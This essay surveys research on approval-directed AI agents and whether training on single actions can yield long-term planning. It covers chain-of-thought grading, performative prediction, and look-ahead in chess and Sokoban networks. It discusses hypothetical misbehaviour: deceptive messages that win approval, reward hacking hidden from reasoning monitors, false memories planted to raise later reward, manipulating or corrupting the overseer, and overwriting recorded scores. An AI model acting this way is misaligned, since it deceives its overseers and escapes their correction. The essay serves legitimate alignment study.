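The commenter who had questioned Soares's point also argued that a model far simpler than a whole brain can roughly predict most of a person's behaviour, and that machine learning produces approximate models of this kind. In the commenter's view, a predictor of planners should not need hand-made planning faculties, just as a forecaster can learn to predict the weather without hand-made weather faculties.

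Taylor accepted this. A network with a memory has no planning built into it, but it may learn to plan because planning improves its predictions, and nobody needs to understand how. The disagreement then narrowed to whether people must understand planning to train a *safe* predictor of planners. (Whether trained networks really do learn to plan is a question for experiments.)

The commenter asked whether "safe" meant anything more than "accurate". Taylor answered that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but a partly accurate one might not be. Her example was a system that is very good at planning but mediocre at inferring a person's objective. It could predict people's plans well throughout training but occasionally produce a plan for the wrong objective afterwards.

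Suppose that in every training example Hugh wanted to reach his conference and had no reason to stay at home. "Hugh wants to get to the conference" and "Hugh wants to get to the conference unless his family needs him" then fit the examples equally well. If his daughter falls ill on Monday, a predictor that has learned the simpler objective will predict that he approves of travelling, and it may find an ingenious route around the airport strike. A predictor that plans can therefore pursue a mistaken objective more effectively than a table of rules, which could make the same mistake about Hugh but would not find the route.

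One participant expected such errors to correct themselves, because a system using a predictor with a bad theory of choice would switch to a closely related predictor with a better theory after seeing examples where the better one predicts more accurately. The discussion raised the problem that if predictors can differ in N yes-or-no respects, covering every combination takes 2^N predictors, or more than a million for N = 20. A system that can adjust one respect at a time has only 20 adjustments to consider. Either way, the correction comes after the examples, so it does little to prevent a mistake that causes irreversible harm the first time.

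### Moving the problem into the model

IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* quotes a critic who thought that predicting approval "by modeling humans" might only hide the unsolved issues, which would reappear inside whatever system models the humans.

Christiano reported on Arbital a specific version of this objection from Yudkowsky. A system that studies people may conclude that they take and approve of the actions that maximize expected utility. It then has to decide what counts as utility and how to reason about alternatives, and its answers may differ from theirs. It could calculate that an action that kills the users has the highest utility, and therefore predict that they would approve of it. Christiano was not persuaded. He thought a human would find this prediction comically bad, so the issue was how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least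 uncertain.

Christiano defended his view with a thought experiment about an AI system that carries out short-term instructions, checks with a person as it goes, and behaves safely. A modified version consults the person only occasionally, and otherwise predicts the person's answer and acts on the prediction. Christiano claimed that the modified system will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original system would have failed too. He added that if the person behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to cause such a failure.

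Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he pointed out that an error can be obvious to a person and still be reasonable given the AI's evidence. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI, going by the first nine, predicts "red" again. He was thinking of human values that past examples don't settle.

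He was more worried about small errors that add up. Suppose that in each round of instructions there is a 1% chance that the person would raise some crucial objection. A system that always acts on its best guess will predict no objection in every round, and each prediction has a 99% chance of being right. But over 100 independent rounds, the chance that a real person would have objected at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

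An approval-directed agent is somewhat better placed, because it maximizes the *expected* rating and so takes unlikely objections into account. But if ratings run from 0 to 1, a 1% chance of an objection lowers the expected rating by at most 0.01. As with the bridge that might collapse, Hugh has to leave room on the scale for disasters. Christiano also suggested training a classifier to flag instructions that a person would have a 1% chance of vigorously opposing. He thought it would catch most instructions that people really would oppose, as long as nothing was optimizing plans to get past it.

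Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how much a system should learn from people. Under the act-based approach described on Arbital, an AI should treat an instruction such as "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. It should also learn from the user's judgements that the user would object to huge side effects. Yudkowsky expected some parts of what people want to be much harder to learn than others. He thought it was plausibly a lot easier to build a cautious system that makes a burrito with few side effects than one that correctly predicts what people would think of the long-term effects of burrito-making AI. Christiano doubted that anyone could specify "do no harm" without relying on predictions of what the user would consider harmful.

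### Imitating someone who has goals

A related argument applies to agents that copy people instead of predicting their ratings. Shah gave imitation as an example of an agent without goals. A commenter objected that if the person being copied is pursuing a goal, the imitator can predict what they would do in a new situation only by performing the same sort of computation as that person. The commenter argued that an imitator that doesn't do this will fail outside the situations it was trained on, and so is hardly an agent.

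Shah answered that the source of the goal matters. Suppose he is pursuing X and his assistant pursues X as a result. If he switches to Y and the assistant switches too, it was aiming at whatever goal he had, not at X itself. He expected such an assistant to lack some of the usual instrumental subgoals, because it would stop pursuing X if he changed his mind.

Another commenter asked what would make the assistant switch goals, since a network trained while Shah pursued X would probably keep pursuing X once training stopped. Shah agreed, and said he had been imagining a system that includes the training process and continues to learn from him. His defence therefore covers an agent that keeps observing or consulting its overseer. It covers a finished, deployed network only if that network has learned how Shah decides to change his goals.

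A person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own aims, but a more capable imitator is still supposed to get better only at imitating the original person. For approval, the corresponding improvement is a more accurate estimate of the same ratings.

The essay *implicit consequentialism* describes the best case for all such designs. A machine that does exactly what its user would tell it to do is a consequentialist if the user is, but its consequentialism "flows through the user's head" and the machine introduces no new goals. The essay concedes that the machine may be optimizing internally and is itself the product of optimization. Any error in that internal process could give the machine a direction that did not come from the user.

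### Approving of thoughts

Christiano proposed internal approval-direction as a solution. If Arthur performs a calculation because it will help him predict Hugh's ratings, he has an internal goal after all. Christiano would instead have Arthur perform the calculation because Hugh would rate *the decision to perform it* highly. Christiano argued that if Hugh's judgements are coherent, a series of thoughts that Hugh approves of should lead to behaviour that Hugh approves of.

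He gave an example from his own programming. He had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization, and the rule worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label. The model could then choose a method, or request more labels when its prediction was uncertain. It would choose the step by predicting which method he would approve of, without calculating the step's consequences.

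Christiano thought this might be better than maximizing Hugh's approval of the final action alone, because of how it treats mistakes in Hugh's ratings. Suppose Arthur could send any of 1,000 messages asking an airline for a refund. One contains a false claim that Hugh would overlook. Hugh would rate that message 0.95 and the best honest one 0.8. If Arthur considers all 1,000 and sends the one he predicts Hugh would rate highest, he sends the false one.

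Now suppose Hugh also rates ways of looking for a message. He gives 0.9 to "adapt a letter that worked before" and 0.2 to "try everything and keep whatever I would rate highest". Arthur adapts an old letter and finds the honest message. Its predicted rating is lower, but Arthur avoids the mistake because he did not search for the message Hugh would rate highest. In Christiano's terms, the false message would have won approval, but not for approved reasons.

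A commenter objected that this only moves the errors down a level. In the example, if Hugh carelessly gives 0.95 to "try everything", Arthur is back to searching all 1,000 messages. The reply was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the options, and iterated amplification is meant to make him so. IssaRice's collection includes a related doubt that an agent maximizing approval still chooses whatever scores highest. Hugh may disapprove of that kind of maximizing, but nobody has specified the mathematics that would replace it.

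Internal approval-direction also responds to Taylor's concern about planning that people can't follow. She understood the approach as an attempt to make a system's internal planning resemble planning that humans understand, by supervising the intermediate steps. Without that supervision, people would be running a system that can make complex plans by methods they don't know.

### The regress

Arthur has to think to find out whether Hugh would approve of a thought. If he needs Hugh's approval for that thinking too, he can never start. If each check takes ten steps and each step needs its own check, the fifth level alone contains 100,000 steps, none of which is work on the refund.

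Christiano accepted that approval-direction stops making sense for low-level decisions. A program moves a number from one register to another because that is the next instruction, not because it judges that Hugh would approve. But he pointed out that goal-directed agents are in the same position. A chess program does not calculate whether each processor operation will help it win. Its programmer or a learning process chose the operations because they tend to produce good moves. Similarly, an approval-directed agent can follow simple heuristics without thinking about approval, as long as something chose them because they lead to behaviour that Hugh approves of.

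This stops the regress, but the outcome then depends on the choice of heuristics. In an essay a year later, Christiano compared two ways of organizing the parts of an agent. Every part could aim to maximize V, the approval of the agent's final action, or each part *i* could have its own standard, Vᵢ, for how good its step is. He preferred separate standards where designers could implement them. He also observed that ordinary training can be described as a set of simple heuristics connecting each Vᵢ to V, and warned that if the heuristics are too crude, the parts may in effect be maximizing V after all.

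One practical reason to expect internal planning is that, as Christiano noted, data of the form "X leads to Y" is much more plentiful than data of the form "the user approves of X". If training keeps whichever heuristics improve the final rating, it doesn't take into account whether Hugh would approve of the thoughts themselves. Christiano also granted that goal-directed and approval-directed heuristics would often coincide, because a person deciding what a function should do next frequently asks what result they want. So the regress does not make internal approval-direction impossible, but below some level one can only hope that training has selected heuristics Hugh would approve of.

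### A flawed optimizer inside one decision

Christiano also addressed the case where the parts do maximize V. He argued that even a very bad form of internal goal-direction has no obvious bad consequences if the goal is only to find the action with the highest V. Bad actions will score badly, and the agent can correct its methods over time. A flaw would cause a disaster only if, while the agent was choosing a single action, its internal workings produced a situation where a mistake about rational choice led to irreversible trouble. He found this implausible in most cases.

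His one counterexample was that someone might extort the part of the AI that manages its memory. They might run many copies of that part in settings that reward forgetting, so that it drops a critical fact. He thought this was worth considering eventually but did not take it very seriously.

Taylor partly agreed that there is more room for error in optimizing a mathematical function than in optimizing the universe. If several optimizers each propose an input, and at least one of them is good, a designer can simply use the best proposal:

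$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}} f(x)$$

The bad optimizers do no harm, because their proposals score lower. She thought the main danger was that all the best "function optimizers" might care about the real world, because nobody knew how to build one that cared only about the function.

The method also needs a score that the optimizers do not control. A computer can calculate f(x) for an ordinary mathematical function, but it can only estimate the rating that Hugh would give after hours of thought, and the internal planning is part of how it makes that estimate. If the planning uses an inaccurate model of what Hugh wants, a bad action may not score badly. Christiano's reply works better for a faulty search among actions than for a faulty predictor of their scores.

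How much a single decision includes also matters. IssaRice observes that Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as one action. Shah considered an agent that takes instructions each morning and plans only until the evening, and thought that very powerful optimization over even one day was probably unsafe. Confining an optimizer to one decision is much more reassuring if the decision is which word to write next than if it is how to carry out a day's work.

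### Rating the reasoning of language models

When Taylor wrote, she thought ordinary neural networks could recognize only shallow patterns and could not decide what to think about. Before answering, many language models now write out a *chain of thought*, in which they break a problem into parts and try different approaches. An overseer can rate this text as well as the answer.

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64. It crosses out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct, though the method is invalid. A grader that checks only the answer rewards the model, while one that rates each step marks the crossing-out as wrong. Researchers call step-by-step grading process supervision. It is the nearest common practice to internal approval-direction, since a judge's approval determines which reasoning steps are reinforced.

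The resemblance extends only to the written text. A model produces each word through a vast number of numerical operations, which correspond to Christiano's low-level heuristics, and the grader rates none of them. The written steps may also give an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer, so a grader who approves the text has not necessarily approved the computation that produced it.

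Some developers choose not to grade the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The general reason is that rewarding acceptable-looking thoughts can teach a model to hide the others. Suppose a model writes "the tests check only one value, so I will insert that value" and then does so. If a grader penalizes that sentence, the model can raise its score by giving up the trick or by using it without writing the sentence down. The grader may not be able to tell these apart, and if the model learns to hide the trick, people who read its reasoning to catch cheating lose their evidence.

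This is a serious problem for training a model by approving of its thoughts. Christiano wanted Arthur to choose thoughts that Hugh would *really* approve of, but training can reward only the approval a grader reports after reading what the model wrote. As developers train more heavily on that approval, the text becomes a less reliable record of the model's reasoning.

Keeping graders away from the chain of thought also has a drawback, because reinforcement learning then favours whatever thoughts lead to well-rated outputs, whether or not Hugh would have approved of them. Internal approval-direction was supposed to replace that arrangement. Developers can still have people or other models read the thoughts and flag problems, without using the ratings in training. Hugh can then notice reasoning he dislikes, but the model still does not choose its thoughts because he would approve of them.

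## Can training on single actions still teach an agent to steer the future?

An agent that works on a hard problem over many steps has to store its intermediate results in memory. In *Optimization and goals*, Christiano argues that this memory could bring long-term planning back into an agent that is supposed to take each action for its immediate approval. Programmers may give a system goals deliberately, because that is the easiest way to get the job done, or they may try to leave goals out and fail. Unintended goals would be an odd bug in ordinary software, but Christiano thinks they can arise when the program comes from gradient descent, which improves a network by making many small adjustments to its parameters.

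### An agent with a memory

Christiano's agent has two learned parts. Its memory at step *t* is a list of numbers, sₜ. The function A reads the memory and picks one of two actions, and the function S combines the memory with the latest observation, xₜ, to produce the next memory:

$$a_t = A(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = S(s_t, x_t)$$

To collect training data, the designers let the current version of A and S control a robot. They record its sensor readings and rate by hand each action it could have taken at each step. Training then adjusts A and S together to maximize the sum of the ratings, Σ rₜ(aₜ).

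A's task doesn't involve long-term planning. A is a classifier that labels each memory with the most approved action, and nothing that happens after step *t* affects whether the label was right. But a good S has to choose memories by their future usefulness. Suppose Hugh mentions on Monday where he keeps the spare key, then asks for it on Friday. Remembering the location doesn't improve Monday's ratings, but it greatly improves Friday's. An S that kept only what helped with the next action would discard the location at once.

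Christiano expects a very good S to do this with some sophistication. Because space is limited, S might keep whichever of two facts it predicts will matter more. Because A has little time to compute, S might solve a puzzle in advance and store the answer. S might also leave out a fact that someone is going to repeat anyway, which requires predicting both what will happen in the world and what will be in the agent's memory later. Designers would welcome each of these abilities, but together they amount to consequentialist reasoning about how a current choice affects later ratings.

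### What the recorded data leave out

Now suppose the robot would do better in future if it had a written note of some fact X, but nobody has asked it to write one. If its memory falsely contains "the user asked me to write down X", A will choose to write, since that is what users approve of after such a request. Say, purely for illustration, that writing the note takes two rounds and costs 1 point of approval in each, and that having the note earns an extra 0.5 on each of ten later occasions. The net gain is

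$$-2 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.5 = +3$$

The same false memory scores −2 in training. The training data are a recording, and the robot that made it wrote no note. If a new version of S leads A to choose writing, the ratings penalize that choice twice, but no note appears in the later observations. Training therefore treats the false memory like any other mistake.

After deployment, the agent's choices do change what it observes next. Two descriptions of what S has learned fit the training data equally well: "store whatever leads to approved actions, given how events will go anyway" and "store whatever leads to the most approval in total". They differ only when the agent's own actions can affect events. Christiano expects a good general-purpose learner to notice such effects. For example, forgetting where something is makes a reminder more likely, because the agent will probably get one after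 failing to find it. He also gives a facetious example in which the agent falsely remembers a request to build another AI that maximizes its future reward. It gets no approval while building the AI and a great deal afterwards.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a network that notices such a pattern will exploit it. The network could just as well learn the harmless rule, since the training data fit both. Christiano does not claim to know which it would learn. He thinks a weak S would show neither goals nor human-level reasoning and a sufficiently powerful one might show goals, but that it is unclear whether goals would appear before or after human-level performance. He is wary of any system that behaves as intended only while it is capable enough but not too capable.

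### Christiano's four responses

One response is to assume that any capable system has goals and to design for that. Christiano thought this was premature. It would also give up the advantage that made approval-directed agents interesting.

Another option is to cut the training signal between time steps. S would learn to produce memories that help on the next step, with no credit for helping on later ones, and designers would hope that the same memories stayed useful for longer. Christiano called this a pretty optimistic assumption.

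Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested something close to this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, stores intermediate results at each position in a text, and later positions can read them. In ordinary training, an error in predicting the fiftieth word also adjusts the computation at the tenth. The researchers removed that effect, so each position learned only from its own prediction.

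The first experiment used an artificial task in which a small transformer received a stream of random numbers and occasionally had to add up a function of the previous ten. The efficient method is to compute the function for each number as it arrives, although the result is useless at that step. When the network had to give the sum on 10% of steps, its loss (a measure of error) was 0.016 with ordinary training and 0.97 with the training signal from later steps to earlier computation cut. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26, and the network with the cut signal did no better than that when it had to give the sum on every step.

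Ordinary text was kinder to the idea. Small models of the GPT-2 type lost little, because the features that help predict the next word mostly help with later words too. But preparation for later words mattered more as models grew, and Wu and colleagues no longer considered it negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Cutting the signal is therefore likely to cost most in the capable systems where Christiano's worry applies. (The text in these experiments was fixed, so they measured preparation for the future and not influence over it.)

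Christiano's third response is to have Hugh approve of the memory updates. Hugh would presumably reject a memory of a request he never made. But the memory is a list of numbers, so the engineers would have to work out how the system should store its knowledge. Christiano thought this might be a serious problem but perhaps a manageable one. The problem is easier if the agent keeps its notes in plain language. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu et al. (2026) trained a probe to read signs of later reasoning from the internal states behind a chain of thought, and found some evidence that language models don't plan precisely very far ahead in those states. That is encouraging for an overseer who reads the notes, but it doesn't guarantee that the notes are complete.

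The last response is to wait until the problem appears. Christiano was tempted by this option but hesitated, because he wanted to understand the problem in advance and thought theoretical work could make somewhat more progress before experiments became necessary.

### A game against one's past self

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) experimented with simple learners that are supposed to do well on the present step but could do better later by changing their own future inputs. They call an incentive *hidden* when the learner would not learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. They worried that changing the learning algorithm could reveal the incentive even if the performance measure stayed the same.

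In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot observe. Its rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only the current round's reward and defect every time. It passes the test if it defects and fails if it cooperates, because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve its later position, much as the robot does with its unrequested note.

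In the other test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next round.

Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still short-sighted, but large populations with frequent replacements often failed the tests. A learner that happened to cooperate could be in a better position when the outer process compared scores, and the process then copied it.

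This can't be the whole explanation, because failures also occurred when the comparison came after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggested that the process was also responding to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so its current reward tends to be higher. To separate these causes, they first replaced the outer process with one that maximized total reward over each interval, and cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. They then ran Q-learning with no outer process, again with a discount factor of zero, and it mostly cooperated by the end in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that seldom changes its move mainly gets 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, which can hide the fact that defecting gives a higher reward in any given round.

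However, the Q-learning agent always learned to defect unless the researchers started it in the cooperative state and gave it one artificial memory of a bad defection. The agents in the main version of the game were also tiny, and each policy was a single number. So the experiments show that a zero discount factor does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they give little evidence about how often it fails to produce such behaviour in larger systems.

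The population result seems more relevant to approval-directed agents, because developers also choose between whole systems. Suppose a company releases several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest total approval after a month. Even if the company trained each version on single actions, its choice depends on a month of consequences. In the example above, a version that wrote itself unrequested notes would score 3 points higher.

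The proposed remedy was *context swapping*, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment after every step, so a learner that improves its copy leaves the benefit to the next one. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although it still reached 20% in populations of ten with a comparison after every step. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating.

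Swapping did not work in a simulated news service where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training, which selected recommenders for accuracy, made them accurate sooner but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Only recommenders with more than 60% accuracy showed the extra drift. The researchers thought swapping was unsuitable here because the audiences diverge, so the best recommendations for one copy no longer suit another. They had built drift into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can speed up drift but doesn't measure how much drift real services cause.

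### Who gets the credit?

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, gave a general account of these cases in his essay *Partial Agency* (2019). He considers a network trained by supervised learning, where each question has a recorded correct answer. Suppose a slightly worse answer to one question would make a later question much easier, lowering the network's score by 0.1 now and raising it by 1 later. When the gain arrives, gradient descent strengthens whatever produced the good answer to the later question. It does not specifically strengthen whatever made that question easy, which has already been penalized for the 0.1 drop.

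The manipulation could survive if the same parts of the network both caused the easier question and answered it. Demski thinks this is fragile because other parts, which he compares to parasites, can give the easy answer without giving up the 0.1. They take a share of the credit while the manipulative part shrinks, until it has too little influence to manipulate anything. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it explicitly tracks which earlier actions helped earn later rewards.

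A commenter attributed the effect to the standard assumption that training examples are independent. Demski at first agreed but later thought the assumption was irrelevant, since he could make the same argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that doesn't assume independence. It weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and past accuracy. If one hypothesis has enough weight to change the world and sacrifices some accuracy to make it more predictable, a rival that only predicts the results gains just as much accuracy without that sacrifice.

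Demski's argument also helps explain context swapping. In ordinary population-based training, each learner has its own copy of the environment, so no other learner benefits when it cooperates. Swapping gives the benefit to another learner, which in effect creates the parasites Demski describes. Selection favours changing the future when the learner that makes the change also collects the reward, and crediting earlier actions for later rewards is only one way for that to happen.

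However, a short-sighted learner can still interfere with the present step. Another commenter described a model whose output string triggers a flaw in the software processing it and overwrites the recorded score. Demski agreed that short-sightedness might not rule this out. The theorem by Farquhar and colleagues about their MONA agents leaves the same gap, since it rules out an incentive to control later states and rewards but not present ones. Demski also noted that his argument does not exclude mesa-optimizers (trained systems that search for ways to meet an objective of their own), because all the credit may then go to one coherent structure that parasites cannot imitate.

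### Forecasts that come true because of the forecaster

In the version of Christiano's proposal on Arbital where the approval-directed agent, Arthur, learns from examples, Hugh can enter his rating of an action after the fact. The rating may depend on what Arthur does now, so Arthur's forecast of it depends partly on his prediction of his own behaviour.

Christiano compared Arthur with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes its future reward. Even an AIXI that looked only one step ahead would have an incentive to influence the person giving the reward, but Christiano argued that Arthur has none. Suppose Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 above action X. He normally gives Y 0.6 and X 0.5, but taking X makes him raise all his ratings by 0.2. One-step AIXI chooses X because it would receive 0.7 after X and only 0.6 after Y. Arthur chooses Y because he compares his expected ratings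 for both actions under a single forecast of Hugh's condition, and Y is 0.1 higher under any forecast.

The trouble comes when an action would reverse Hugh's ranking. Suppose Arthur can do nothing or show Hugh an argument that would corrupt his judgement. For illustration, say Hugh would rate doing nothing 0.8 and showing the argument 0.1, and a corrupted Hugh would rate them 0.1 and 1. Let *p* be the probability Arthur assigns to Hugh's being corrupted by the time he enters his ratings. The expected ratings are

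$$\text{do nothing: } 0.8 - 0.7p \qquad\qquad \text{show it: } 0.1 + 0.9p$$

Showing the argument has the higher expected rating if *p* is above about 0.44. If Arthur expects to leave Hugh alone, *p* is near 0, so Arthur leaves him alone. If Arthur expects to corrupt Hugh, *p* is near 1, so Arthur corrupts him. Either forecast is correct once Arthur acts on it, and the rule "take the action with the highest expected rating" does not determine which one he will settle on. One-step AIXI just compares 0.8 with 1 and corrupts Hugh.

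Outsiders could exploit this. In what Christiano called the most pathological case, someone other than Hugh enters fraudulent ratings. Arthur changes his behaviour because he expects these ratings, which gives the intruder the chance to enter them. Such attacks were not Christiano's main concern. He suggested keeping each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control, and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had *not* happened. The second measure is an early form of what researchers later called decoupled approval.

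### Being right and making it easy to be right

Statisticians and computer scientists study the general problem under the name performative prediction. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), traces the word to utterances such as "I promise", which perform an act instead of describing one. If θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys it, *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) gives its expected loss, the *performative risk*, as

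$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z, \theta)\right]$$

where ℓ is the loss on an observation Z. The parameters appear twice, and so there are two ways to lower the loss. The model can fit the data better, or it can change the data into something easier to fit.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two. Before Hugh decides whether he approves of a restaurant, he reads Arthur's forecast, *q*, of the chance that he will approve. The forecast sways him, so his actual chance of approving is 0.3 + 0.5*q*. Suppose Arthur's designers repeatedly retrain him to match the approval rate that his last forecast produced. Starting from a forecast of 0, he moves to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, and approaches 0.6, where the forecast equals the approval rate. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) notes that repeated retraining of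 this kind converges to such a fixed point under certain regularity conditions.

Training Arthur to minimize the performative risk gives a different answer. With squared error as the loss, the risk works out at

$$(0.5q - 0.3)^2 + (0.3 + 0.5q)(0.7 - 0.5q) = 0.3 - 0.1q$$

which is lowest at *q* = 1. Arthur announces that Hugh is certain to approve, and Hugh then approves 80% of the time. The forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, whereas the forecast of 0.6 was exactly right, but the expected error falls from 0.24 to 0.20 because Hugh has become more predictable. A forecaster that learned by reinforcement, with a reward for low error, would have an incentive to do this even if it considered one forecast at a time.

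Retraining to match the data avoids that incentive, but the forecast still influences Hugh. When there is more than one fixed point, as with the corrupting argument, the procedure does not favour the one Hugh would prefer. The influence may also be hard to detect from the ratings alone. *Partially Performative Prediction* deals with the common case where the data also shift for outside reasons, such as the season or a change of policy. If Hugh's ratings drift over a year, Arthur may have caused only part of the drift.

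### Language models and their own output

Language models first learn from existing text, which, like Christiano's recorded observations, stays the same whatever the model does. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023), a pseudonymous researcher, calls such training "consequence-blind". It is still not short-sighted in every sense, because the models take into account how a text will continue, and the training optimizes accuracy over a whole sequence, not just the next word.

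That independence ends when developers train models on AI-generated text, because a model's output can then become part of the training data for its later versions or its successor. By Demski's argument, this does not necessarily reward the model for making future text easier to predict, because a successor can benefit from that text without having given up anything to produce it. The risk is greater if developers also choose which models to keep based on their performance over a long period.

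*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a follow-up to the 2020 paper by one of its authors, discusses using that paper's prisoner's dilemma test on language models. A language model has another way to fail the test, because it has been trained on a lot of text about people playing this game and may cooperate simply by imitating them. One suggestion in the discussion was to use a carefully chosen invented language, different enough from the training text to make imitation a less likely explanation.

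## Do trained networks contain search with goals of its own?

A network may try to shape the future even if training gives it no incentive to, because it may contain a search aimed at something other than Hugh's approval. For this to happen, training would have to produce internal search, and that search would have to serve an objective beyond the rating of the present action. Researchers have found some evidence of internal search in game-playing networks and language models, but the debate over whether such a search would acquire its own goal still rests mostly on theory.

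### Look-ahead in a chess network

Search is easier to recognize in chess than in most activities, because programmers have spent decades writing chess programs that search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for it in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines a neural network with a conventional search program, but the researchers studied only the network, which takes a single position and produces a probability for each legal move. Without the search program, the network still has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

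The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for them, and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should have information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

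Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test each square separately. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential of the other squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

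They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Zeroing one number in it, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe they trained on the network's internal numbers identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

So Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. This doesn't show that it generates several lines of play, evaluates them and keeps the best, because the researchers looked only for the winning line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly between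 positions. That still doesn't show that the network chooses between lines by comparing their results.

Leela's training is relevant to approval-directed agents because the search program in its practice games is a little like Hugh. The program explores the possible moves and visits the promising ones more often, and the network learns to match those visit counts, one position at a time. The program therefore works out where the moves lead and judges them, and the network learns to predict its judgement. The comparison is inexact, because a second output of the same network learns to predict who will win. If this reading is right, Leela looks ahead because that helps it predict a far-sighted judge, even though it receives its feedback on single moves.

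### Finding the right move and playing another

Look-ahead does not always decide what Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the right move appeared in a middle layer, but the network finally chose a worse one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved under nearly the same selection criteria. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

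The researchers repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as before, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The network seemed to fail these puzzles because it had learned to prefer safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead of the winning one. When the researchers pushed the network's internal activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of them.

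The network's other output estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A search that compared the results of both moves and kept the better one would have played the correct move. Look-ahead therefore seems to be one of several influences on Leela's decision, and some of the others are simple habits.

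The network's preference for safe play is also a recent example of a tendency that the training target did not call for. Sandmann and colleagues checked what the target would have been in the forgotten puzzles and found almost all of its weight on the winning move. But the tendency is probably just a habit that serves the network well in most games. An approval-directed agent could acquire a similar habit, such as avoiding short connections even when Hugh would approve of one, without having any goal beyond his approval. This network also did not learn from human ratings, so the experiment does not show how often training on them produces such tendencies.

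### Boxes and rhymes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner. They could read from its internal activity where it would later go and which way it would push each box. When they altered these internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

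The plans developed over several rounds of computation, and the agent solved more levels when it had extra rounds before moving. Bush and colleagues thought the process strongly resembled a search working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This comes closest of the examples here to evaluating alternatives, although their description of the search relies on inspecting particular cases. The agent also learned from rewards that gave credit for later steps, so the result does not show what training on single actions would have produced.

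Language models plan too, at least over short distances. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The model therefore represents more than one possible ending and writes towards one of them. The experiment doesn't establish how it chooses between them, and the plan covers only one line of verse.

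### Several objectives, one set of ratings

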